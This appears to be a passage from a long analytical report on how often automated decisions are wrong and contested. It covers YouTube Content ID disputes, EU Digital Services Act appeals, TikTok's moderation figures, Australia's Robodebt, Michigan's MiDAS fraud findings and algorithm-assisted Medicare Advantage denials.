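About 8.7 million disputes succeeded in 2025, equal to 0.35% of all Content ID claims. This share is only a rough minimum for the error rate, because claimants review the disputes themselves and some of the claims that lapsed were presumably valid. It also doesn't count errors among the 99.5% of claims that nobody disputed.

Researchers can look for errors among those claims by uploading test videos. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode and checked which ones Content ID flagged. They report rates of 45% for both over-enforcement (flagging videos that should have been left alone) and under-enforcement. They blame the over-enforcement on copyright trolls, who exploit copyright claims for gain. They consider the matching technology advanced and attribute the imbalances mainly to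 YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID.

The 45% figure can't be applied to all of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims, because the researchers chose the test videos and ordinary uploads may contain a very different mix of material. But the result makes it hard to treat the low dispute rate as evidence of accuracy.

A music professor named Kaiser ran a smaller test after Content ID flagged a video with music in the background. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*, the claim arrived less than three minutes after the upload, although the 1962 recording was in the public domain under German law. Kaiser disputed the claim and YouTube soon restored the video. The pattern appeared only when Kaiser opened a second account, uploaded more copyright-free music and received further claims, on works by Bartok, Schubert, Puccini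 and Wagner. Bechtold and colleagues found that Content ID does not account for differences between countries' copyright laws, which may explain some of these claims.

Some uploaders contest claims in public. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) examines videos in which YouTube creators describe their experiences with copyright enforcement, challenge claims against them and criticise the system as a whole. A creator with a large audience can draw attention to a fault this way without filing a dispute, and the objection then doesn't count towards YouTube's dispute rate.

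### Appeal rights under the Digital Services Act

Platforms can remove posts and suspend accounts for many reasons besides copyright. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain these decisions to users and let them appeal to the platform for free. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts.

The Act addresses complaints that users were making before it existed. In the Myers West survey cited by Lyons and colleagues, 230 of the 519 users (44%) had appealed against a platform's decision. Some knew they could appeal but were given no instructions. Others never got a reply or could not reach a human. The 44% is not directly comparable with the roughly 0.5% of Content ID claims that uploaders dispute, because the survey counted people who had ever appealed, whereas YouTube counts disputes per claim, and someone with dozens of claims may dispute only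 one.

In the first two years under the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions, so in most appeals a platform was deciding whether it had applied its own rules correctly.

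Platforms began using common templates for their reports with the figures for the second half of 2025. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the results for the largest platforms and found that they had reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39.1%, in full or in part. Google Search is not in this total because it gave no outcomes for its 17.8 million complaints. The services differ widely:

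| Service | Complaints, July–December 2025 | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% | 7,120,000 |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% | 673,000 |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% | 2,040,000 |
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% | 481,000 |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% | 287,000 |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% | 15,000 |

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act provides to a "self-graded error rate". But it covers only contested decisions, so it can stay the same while the number of errors doubles, as in the earlier example of the two hypothetical offices. SHEIN's figure does not mean that 93.5% of its moderation decisions were wrong. Its sellers may complain mainly when they can prove their case, or they may win by supplying a document that was missing the first time, in which case the original decision was reasonable.

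YouTube's 9.6% reversal rate is far below the 67.4% of Content ID disputes that uploaders won in the same year, so those disputes can make up only a small part of the complaints in the table. YouTube reviews its own moderation decisions and has to act to reverse one, whereas the claimant reviews a Content ID dispute, and the claim disappears if they do nothing. Many of the moderation complaints may also have had little merit. In the same six months, YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for filing "manifestly unfounded complaints", over 90% of all such suspensions by the largest platforms. Since YouTube decides which complaints are unfounded, these figures can't show whether it received many bad complaints or judged them too strictly.

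Users complain about moderation far more often than they dispute Content ID claims. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers 630 million statements of reasons that eight social media platforms filed for this period, one for each moderation action. TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, the four with the most complaints, received about 37.7 million. This gives a contest rate of roughly 6%, about twelve times the rate for Content ID. The estimate is crude because people can also complain that a platform has left harmful content up. Still, a free appeal with no risk of a copyright strike ought to attract more objections.

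Users who can appeal a moderation decision may still be unable to explain why it was wrong. The Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram do not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to an appeal, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A reviewer who sees only the original post may miss context that made it acceptable, such as that the user was quoting a slur to condemn it.

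### Taking a dispute outside the platform

Very few users take their disputes to an independent body. Maynard counted 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms had decided. Many people don't know they can do this. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, has called itself and its counterparts "Europe's best-kept-secret" (quoted in Tech Buzz Ireland, *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*).

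Those who do persist usually win. Platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 out-of-court disputes decided in those six months. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to get this far, or that platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions. Platforms often fail to hand over the material in dispute, which probably explains much of their loss rate.

Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the disputed content and may find for the user by default if it does not arrive within 30 days. According to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, the centre made about 10,300 decisions, 72% of them by default. Including defaults, users won 88% of the time, close to Maynard's figure for all the dispute bodies. When the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases.

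The defaults may also explain an apparent jump in users' success. The Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The centre began accepting disputes over suspended accounts in June 2025. These soon became its largest category, but platforms supplied the content in very few of them. By the end of March 2026, the centre had reviewed fewer than 150 account suspensions, out of more than 5,000 eligible disputes, and had overturned 35% of those.

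The centre reviewed nearly 600 cases about posts that a platform had removed and overturned 52% of the decisions. In the TikTok cases, it overturned 41 decisions and upheld 42. Users succeeded most often when they complained that a platform had left harmful content up, winning 63% of the cases the centre reviewed. In these disputes, the person who noticed the mistake was often someone who had reported the post rather than its author.

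A win at the centre may not change much, because its decisions are not binding and take 65 days on average. Platforms don't consistently tell the centre whether they have acted on its decisions. The centre also does not handle copyright, so an uploader can't contest a Content ID claim there.

### TikTok's conflicting error counts

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and TikTok put the accuracy of the automated decisions at 97.6%. These figures imply about 105 million automated removals, of which about 2.5 million were wrong. But TikTok reversed 7.1 million decisions after users complained in the same period, nearly three times the implied number of errors.

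Mistakes by human moderators could account for only part of the difference. About 6.9 million removals were not fully automated, and TikTok would have had to reverse two thirds of them to produce the other 4.6 million reversals.

The two figures probably cover different kinds of decision. The 112 million are removals of videos, livestreams, advertisements, product listings and comments. The Act also lets users challenge account suspensions and reduced visibility of their posts, and lets people who report a post object if the platform leaves it up. Maynard's count of reversals includes partial ones, and some of the complaints must concern decisions from before July. Maynard warns that platforms differ in how they define a complaint. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with the consistency and completeness of reporting by all eight platforms they examined, and some platforms' reports did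 not match the information they had given to the EU's public database.

TikTok may also measure accuracy in a way that misses most undetected errors. In its first report under the Act, TikTok (2023) said the relevant measure of its automated moderation was the outcome of users' appeals against automated removals of videos and advertisements. Its next report covered more types of automated action. If TikTok still relies on appeals, an automated removal counts as wrong only when someone appeals and wins. The 2.4% would then be a lower bound on the error rate, because the other 97.6% would include every wrong removal that nobody challenged. Mobile Marketing Reads says the decisions were "later confirmed as accurate", but on this definition TikTok would not have checked most of them.

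Other TikTok figures also give reinstatement rates above 2.4%. In the second half of 2024, before it counted comments, TikTok removed about 22.7 million items in the EU, including advertisements, according to Social Media Today. It reinstated almost 1.5 million, or 6.6%, after users contested the decision, according to The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025). Worldwide, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

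Both rates combine automated and human removals, so they don't directly contradict the 2.4%. If 2.4% of the 152.6 million videos that automated systems took down worldwide were removed wrongly, and TikTok reinstated all of those, the remaining reinstatements would amount to 21% of the videos removed in other ways, almost nine times the automated rate. That gap could arise even if human moderators were no worse at the job. If software removes the obvious violations and leaves the doubtful ones to people, people will make more decisions that are open to challenge, as rights holders do when they make manual claims on YouTube.

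TikTok has since come to rely slightly more on automation. In the first half of 2026, automated systems made 94.1% of its removals in the EU. It had 3,738 human moderators for the region, 41% fewer than in October 2024 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). With fewer moderators, TikTok may depend more on its users to point out mistakes.

None of these EU complaint totals separates appeals against automated decisions from appeals against human ones. TikTok should be able to separate them, since it used the outcomes of appeals to evaluate automated moderation in its 2023 report. For readers to compare the two, TikTok would have to publish the number of automated and human decisions of each type, how many of them users appealed, and how many of those appeals succeeded.

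## Automated welfare debts in Australia and Michigan

Welfare recipients in Australia and Michigan who did not answer a computer-generated query could end up owing the government thousands of dollars, far more than the little advertising revenue a YouTube creator usually loses by ignoring a mistaken copyright claim. The Australian scheme, widely known as Robodebt, is the Centrelink system whose low number of complaints Christian Porter cited as a success in 2017. Michigan's system, MiDAS, issued fraud accusations against tens of thousands of unemployed people between 2013 and 2015.

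Both systems applied fixed rules written by people, and neither used machine learning. Anyone with a calculator and the right payslips could have shown the fault without having to understand a complicated model. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) describes Robodebt as little more than an existing data-matching process with the human investigation removed. Carney is an Australian law professor who ruled on Robodebt cases as a tribunal member.

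### How averaging created debts

Unemployment and student benefits in Australia depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but employers gave the tax office a total for a longer period. When this total did not match what the recipient had reported, and the recipient did not explain why, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights. If the person had received more than this average allowed, Centrelink demanded the difference. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces this account from the 2023 report of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence.

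In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight to a person with no income and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A casual worker earns $1,500 in each of four fortnights and claims no benefit. She then has no shifts for six fortnights and claims the full $500 each time. Her employer keeps her on its payroll throughout and reports that she earned $6,000 over the ten fortnights.

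| Per fortnight | Four fortnights with work | Six fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,500 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $500 |
| Averaged earnings | $600 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $250 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $250 |

She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of $1,500 (6 × $250), and a 10% penalty could bring it to $1,650. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, but many recipients have irregular work. Before Robodebt, staff averaged income fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was realistic.

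Before the scheme began, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had reason to expect errors. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 compared averaged debts with amounts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were or how many people owed nothing.

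### Making recipients disprove a debt

Under the older process, a compliance officer had to establish that a debt existed. The officer examined the file, contacted the recipient and could use legal powers to get payroll records from an employer. Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who received an income figure and had to show that it was wrong, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. They had no reason to have kept their payslips that long. The department trusted the computer's figure over the recipient's word, as Britain's Post Office did with branch operators who disputed its accounting software.

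Anyone who did not respond got an averaged debt by default. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed. The Commission concluded that if the response rate stayed the same at full scale, 60% of cases would end in a debt that was probably inaccurate. Later figures were only somewhat better. In The New Daily's *Centrelink plans 1.6 million robo-debt reviews* (2019), the department said that about 30% of people never engaged with the review and that 30% of those who started did not finish. If so, about half completed it (70% × 70%).

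Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that some recipients could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Their silence did not mean that they agreed with the figure. Centrelink was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but it applied the warning flags on their files inconsistently and often let them lapse.

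In the earlier example of two offices, the error rate and the chance that someone contests an error were separate. Under Robodebt they were linked, because a recipient who could not deal with the first letter was more likely to get a wrong debt and probably less likely to appeal it. Errors therefore accumulated among the people the department was least likely to hear from.

### More accusations and fewer checks

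Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain an overpayment. Carney compares this with 20,000 new debts a week under Robodebt. That pace can't have lasted, because the scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts in total, against 526,000 people, an average of about 3,500 a week. Still, the number of unfounded debts in an average year was about nine times the number of files staff used to review.

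Carney (2018) notes in *Robo-Debt Illegality* that only 7% of discrepancies used to result in a debt. In the second half of 2016, about 80% of completed Robodebt reviews did. The old figure may mostly reflect how few cases staff had time to investigate, rather than how many people they investigated and cleared. Robodebt began with about 867,000 discrepancies from three tax years, or 289,000 a year, and the 20,000 files that staff used to investigate each year are 7% of that.

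If so, automation both removed the check of each file and extended debt recovery to a much larger group of people whom staff had considered less likely to owe money. The Commission thought the files that staff had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the real overpayments for those years. Even an accurate system would have found less among the rest.

### Few debts reached a tribunal

Recipients could appeal for free to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace Centrelink's decision with its own. Carney calculates that only one in 2,000 Robodebts reached the tribunal, which would be about 400 cases. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports slightly higher counts from the Royal Commission. In 431 cases, Centrelink's use of averaging left tribunal members unsatisfied that the debt was accurate, and in another 114 they accepted averaging. Together,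 that is about one case for every 1,500 debts.

Members rejected averaging in 79% of the cases where they considered it. The Commission found that the 114 decisions accepting it did not address the relevant law. Appeals were rare, but their outcomes gave the department good reason to stop the scheme.

People had to complete two internal reviews before going to the tribunal, although the law required only one. Carney also describes a deliberate practice of refusing or delaying the formal decision that people needed to appeal. Darren O'Donovan, an administrative law lecturer, told The New Daily (2019) that people had paid more than 150,000 debts without a review.

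Nobody knows how many people asked for an internal review over the life of the scheme, because the department did not label Robodebt cases. Staff had to search files by hand for suspiciously steady runs of fortnightly earnings just to count the tribunal cases for the Commission. The only comparison with the human process is Alan Tudge's claim that the rate of formal reviews had stayed at about 1.6%.

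Even so, people may have been contesting a much smaller share of the errors. If one in ten of the older debts was wrong and only people with wrong debts asked for a review, a review rate of 1.6% would mean that they contested 16% of the wrong debts. If all the averaged debts were wrong, the same review rate would mean that people contested only 1.6% of the wrong debts.

The one-in-ten figure is invented. All the averaged debts were wrong in the sense that they lacked proper evidence, but some recipients may have been overpaid and so had less reason to object. They could also easily miss the lack of evidence, because they would need some legal knowledge to see that Centrelink had to prove the debt.

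### Rulings that corrected one case at a time

Carney gave his first Robodebt ruling on 8 March 2017. He found that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment, and he directed the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain. The department did not appeal, and one of its lawyers concluded that the decision contained no legal error. But Centrelink kept using averaging in other people's cases for another 32 months.

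It could do this because rulings at the tribunal's first level bound the department only in the case at hand. The hearings were private, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. An appeal would have moved the case to a public hearing, but Carney counts about 210 rulings against the scheme's legality that the government did not appeal. The Commission found that the department also failed to tell other tribunal members about these rulings or about its choice not to challenge them. Each new applicant had to make the argument again, usually without knowing that others had already won with it.

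Carney's term on the tribunal ended in September 2017, and the government did not renew it. The Commission did not find enough evidence to infer that the government did this to avoid scrutiny. Leaving the tribunal freed Carney to criticise the scheme publicly. An article he published in April 2018, together with another tribunal ruling, prompted officials to seek outside legal advice.

### Warnings inside the government

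In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not comply with the legislation. Human Services officials kept the plan but removed the references to averaging from the proposal. The version that ministers received in 2015 included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed". The Commission concluded that this had misled Cabinet.

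Staff noticed the problem as well. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with her supervisor, a help desk and two directors in 2016, and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. The Commission found that the department's head did not engage with her concerns. Also in January 2017, another Centrelink worker told a journalist about specific faults, such as counting income twice when the system misidentified an employer. The worker also said staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people had already provided. The department publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect but then added a manual check.

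The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation after complaints in early 2017 was one of the best chances to end the scheme. The Commission found that Social Services and Human Services had both deceived the Ombudsman. Social Services withheld its 2014 legal advice. After the Ombudsman learned of the legal doubts from another document, Social Services falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the process to address them. The Ombudsman relied heavily on an assurance that the scheme was lawful, and officials later cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. Two years later, the head of Human Services persuaded the Ombudsman to drop a section on legality from a follow-up report.

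In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice concluding that the averaging was not permissible. The department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

### The court cases and compensation

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took the question to court in February 2019, when it filed a Federal Court case for Madeleine Masterton. Within five days, the department recalculated her debt. The Commission found that the government's strategy was to avoid a judgment on averaging. Legal Aid brought a second case in June for Deanna Amato.

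By then, a government lawyer had advised that Masterton had good prospects. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser in court matters, gave an opinion on averaging. The opinion took five weeks to reach the minister, but it finally led the government to act. On 19 November, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on the basis of averaging alone. Eight days later, a court order in Amato's case declared her debt unlawful. Because the order was public and dealt with a flaw common to all the averaged debts, the government could no longer treat the outcome as relevant to only one recipient.

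A class action began on the day of the announcement, and the government settled it in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. It had also agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel the debts. The government had expected the scheme to save $4.8 billion, but the Commission estimated a net cost of $565 million. People affected by Robodebt later argued that the first settlement was too low. A new settlement in September 2025 added $475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved that settlement on 23 June 2026.

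Australia has since replaced the tribunal. Under a 2024 law, the new one can publish anonymised rulings from its first level, and its president must notify ministers of systemic problems. The first notice, in December 2024, concerned another error in how officials had assigned earnings to fortnights. The department had already paused the recovery of affected debts, and the council that received the notice decided not to hold an inquiry. But the tribunal did not detect a separate problem with automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments, which had not complied with the law since April 2022. Carney thinks the reforms protect individuals fairly well but cannot be relied on to find systemic errors, because so few wrong decisions reach the tribunal.

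The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had also recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, whether or not anyone had complained. BTW Media reports that work on auditing and a legal framework for automated decisions was still under way in March 2026. From 10 December 2026, a change to privacy law will require organisations to disclose certain uses of automated decisions in their privacy policies, but not to explain how the systems work.

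### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced software called MiDAS in October 2013 and let it decide many fraud cases without human involvement until August 2015. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a 2019 federal appeals court decision, summarizes what claimants who sued alleged about the process. When an employer's information did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. It also spread a person's earnings over a whole three-month period, so someone who lost a job halfway through and truthfully reported no income afterwards could appear to have lied.

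Claimants had ten days to answer. If they did not respond, or if their answers matched what the rules treated as fraud, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud. This went further than Robodebt, because it turned a mismatch into a finding of intentional dishonesty rather than only a debt. The agency could demand the benefits back along with a penalty of four times that amount, so a claimant accused of fraudulently collecting $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest.

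The agency often sent both the questionnaire and the decision only to the claimant's online account. Many people no longer checked these accounts after they stopped claiming benefits. They could miss both the questionnaire and the 30-day appeal deadline, and discover the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

After a union and several claimants sued in federal court, the agency reviewed its past findings. It first checked 22,427 fully automated findings and found that 93% were wrong. A larger review, reported in 2017, covered 40,195 fully automated findings and 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The agency concluded that 85% of the fully automated findings and 44% of the others were wrong, about 44,000 in all.

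This review is much better evidence about errors than an overturn rate, because it also covered people who had not appealed. It doesn't show what share of the wrong findings people had contested. The gap between 85% and 44% also doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped, since they may have handled different kinds of cases. But 44% of the accusations were false even with staff involved, so having a person somewhere in the process was not an adequate check.

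*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* was a class action on behalf of people whose money the state had taken. The agency argued that they had sued too late. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from the day the state seized someone's property, not from the day it issued a fraud notice. This mattered to people who had never seen the notice. In July 2022, the court ruled 4–3 that the claimants could seek damages for a violation of their constitutional right to due process. Three months later, the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

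### What automation changed

Automation reduced the work needed to accuse people. Michigan's fraud findings rose to about five times their earlier level under MiDAS, and Robodebt let Australia pursue discrepancies that staff had never had time to open. Investigators had been expected to ask whether a mismatch between records had an innocent explanation, but both systems made accusations without anyone doing so.

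But Robodebt's central error did not depend on software. From July 2015, a year before the online system went live, staff ran a manual version of the programme, and the department's use of averaging rose sharply. After the criticism in early 2017, the department restored a manual step before averaging. The share of people who ended up without a debt seems to have risen, from about 20% of completed reviews to about 48% of those who received a first letter, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Staff still used averaging, which was unlawful, for people who did not supply their own records.

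Poor notice was a separate failure and an easier one to fix. Michigan could have mailed paper letters to people who no longer used their online accounts without changing any of its rules. More of them would have answered in time, and the agency would have learned of the false accusations sooner. Better letters would have helped less in Australia, where many people understood that Centrelink wanted old payslips but no longer had them.

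Poverty, illness and fear of losing benefits also discouraged people from appealing under the older, human processes. These obstacles help explain why so few people contested their debts, but not why the number of wrong debts rose. The obstacles did more harm once the government required recipients to prove that their debts were wrong.

Official resistance best explains why Robodebt lasted so long. By early 2017, recipients, staff, journalists and a tribunal member had identified the fault, but the departments kept the scheme going by concealing legal advice and avoiding public rulings. An older case suggests that a mass error can end much faster. In the 1970s, officials used a blanket policy, without computers, to refuse unemployment payments to school leavers over the summer break. Carney cites the barrister Peter Hanks, who pointed out that the High Court ruled on a challenge to that policy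 within months.

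## Algorithm-assisted denials in US health insurance

When a US health insurer refuses to cover a treatment, the patient has a doctor who considers it necessary and often a hospital that wants the matter resolved. Either can appeal on the patient's behalf, whereas most people who received a wrong Robodebt letter had to spot and contest the mistake themselves. Even so, in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal insurance programme for older Americans, patients and their doctors appeal only about one denial in nine. People seldom appealed human reviewers' decisions either, so the low share doesn't by itself show that AI discourages appeals.

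### How software enters the decision

Under prior authorisation, a doctor or hospital must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. Nearly all Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require it for some services, usually expensive ones. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires it for only a few. Medicare Advantage insurers receive a fixed payment per member, so they keep more of it when they cover less care. If they refuse a request, the patient can pay for the treatment, go without it or appeal.

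Many disputes concern care after a hospital stay. A patient recovering from a fall or stroke might go to a skilled nursing facility for short-term nursing and therapy, or to a rehabilitation facility for more intensive therapy. A critically ill patient might go to a long-term care hospital.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes several tools that UnitedHealthcare, one of the largest insurers, tested or used for such requests. One model approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. Another pointed the reviewing nurse or doctor to evidence in the file, which saved six to ten minutes per request. A third, nH Predict, uses the records of similar patients to estimate how much care a patient will need. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealthcare's parent group bought in 2020. In a 2019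 case, nH Predict projected that a patient would need 16.6 days in a nursing facility. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day.

Insurers say that their software can only approve requests and that a human makes every final decision to deny one for medical reasons. This would make the denials AI-assisted rather than automated. But when UnitedHealthcare tested its approval model, reviewers who used it denied more requests. The company said these reviewers had found evidence against treatment that the original review had missed. If so, the model helped them correct wrong approvals, a kind of error that no patient would appeal. The reviewers may instead have deferred to the software. The news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealthcare set performance goals that included keeping closely to an algorithm's recommendations.

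### What happens on appeal

An insurer that denies a request must tell the patient about the right to appeal. The appeals process has five levels, and the first appeal goes back to the insurer. If the insurer upholds its decision or misses the deadline, the case passes automatically to an independent reviewer hired by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. The last three levels are, in order, a federal hearings office, the Medicare Appeals Council and a federal judge. A patient who appeals once can therefore get an outside opinion without doing anything more, unlike people who contested a Robodebt.

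The newest annual figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7%, compared with 6.4% in 2023 and 7.4% in 2022. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of appealed denials, a share that has been above 80% every year since 2019. Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 decisions in 2024, while about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

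A reversal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document. Insurers also have a reason to give in, because their plan's official quality rating suffers if the independent reviewer disagrees with them (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*, 2026).

The Senate report cites an audit that gives a better idea of how many errors people miss. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), reviewed a sample of denials from 2019. It found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules and that insurers should have approved them. People appealed 7.5% of denials that year. Even if every appeal had concerned a wrong denial, people would have contested at most 58% of the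 errors (7.5 ÷ 13). This is a rough ceiling, since the two figures may not cover quite the same denials, and the true share is probably lower because some people must have appealed correct decisions.

The HHS inspector general returned to the subject in June 2026 with two reports on care after a hospital stay, including *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The table compares their results with KFF's, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

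| Requests | Denied | Denials that people appealed | Appealed denials reversed | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Medicare Advantage, rehabilitation facilities | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
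| Traditional Medicare, selected services, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% |

In 2022, people appealed just 6.4% of traditional Medicare's denials. Human reviewers presumably issued those denials, because the programme did not begin testing AI for prior authorisation until 2026. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials that people appealed rose while insurers were adopting new tools. If the tools discouraged appeals, something else must have increased them by more.

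### Denial rates before and after the new tools

The Senate investigation obtained yearly denial rates from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which insurers do not have to publish.

| Insurer and type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
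| UnitedHealthcare, long-term care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, and it started transferring its post-acute care to naviHealth in 2021. Its denials of nursing facility requests rose from about 3,000 in 2019 to 34,000 in 2022. The company's overall denial rate barely changed, so the published figures did not show this increase.

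But the timing doesn't show that nH Predict caused the increase. Denial rates also rose steeply for rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals, where naviHealth has told a court it does not use nH Predict. Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate for nursing facilities was lower in 2022 than in 2019. In April 2021, CVS introduced its own AI tool to cut spending on nursing facilities, and its denial rate hardly changed. An insurer's decision to review requests more strictly may matter more than whether it has an algorithm, although an algorithm can make stricter reviews cheaper.

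Denial rates also depend on how often an insurer requires prior approval. In 2024, UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate among the large insurers KFF compared (12.8%) and Elevance the lowest (4.2%). But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth only one, so each denied about 13 requests for every 100 members. An insurer that stops requiring approval for routine services will see its denial rate rise even if it refuses no more care than before.

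### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

STAT's 2023 reporting on the nH Predict algorithm drew public attention to a pattern that a single patient could hardly have seen. That November, the estate of Gene B. Lokken became the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action against UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, describes the plaintiffs as estates of patients whose coverage for care after a hospital stay had ended. AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* quotes the plaintiffs' allegation that UnitedHealth used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to refuse care.

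The complaint alleges that over 90% of the denials are reversed when patients appeal, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. No court has ruled on either figure. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) notes that the first has circulated online as a "90% error rate". But it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, which can be very different from the share of all denials that were wrong. In the inspector general's figures, insurers reversed 95% of the nursing facility denials that people appealed, but people appealed only 18%. Even if insurers reversed only wrong denials, anywhere from 17% to 99% of all the denials could have been wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were.

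The alleged appeal rate of 0.2% is far below the federal rates and may have been calculated differently. The inspector general's nursing facility figures aren't directly comparable because they cover requests for admission, while the lawsuit is about stays that UnitedHealth allegedly cut short.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It also told the Senate subcommittee that the tool did not decide whether a patient should enter a facility. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) does not resolve how the company used the tool, leaving that question for a later stage of the case. The court had earlier ruled that federal Medicare law barred several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but it let two contract claims proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services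 staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

The case may therefore reveal more about who made the decisions than how many were wrong. A patient could have a claim because software replaced the promised doctor, even if a doctor would also have refused the care, but a patient whom a doctor wrongly refused would have no such claim. One of the plaintiffs' proposed measures of damages is the amount members overpaid for their plans, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

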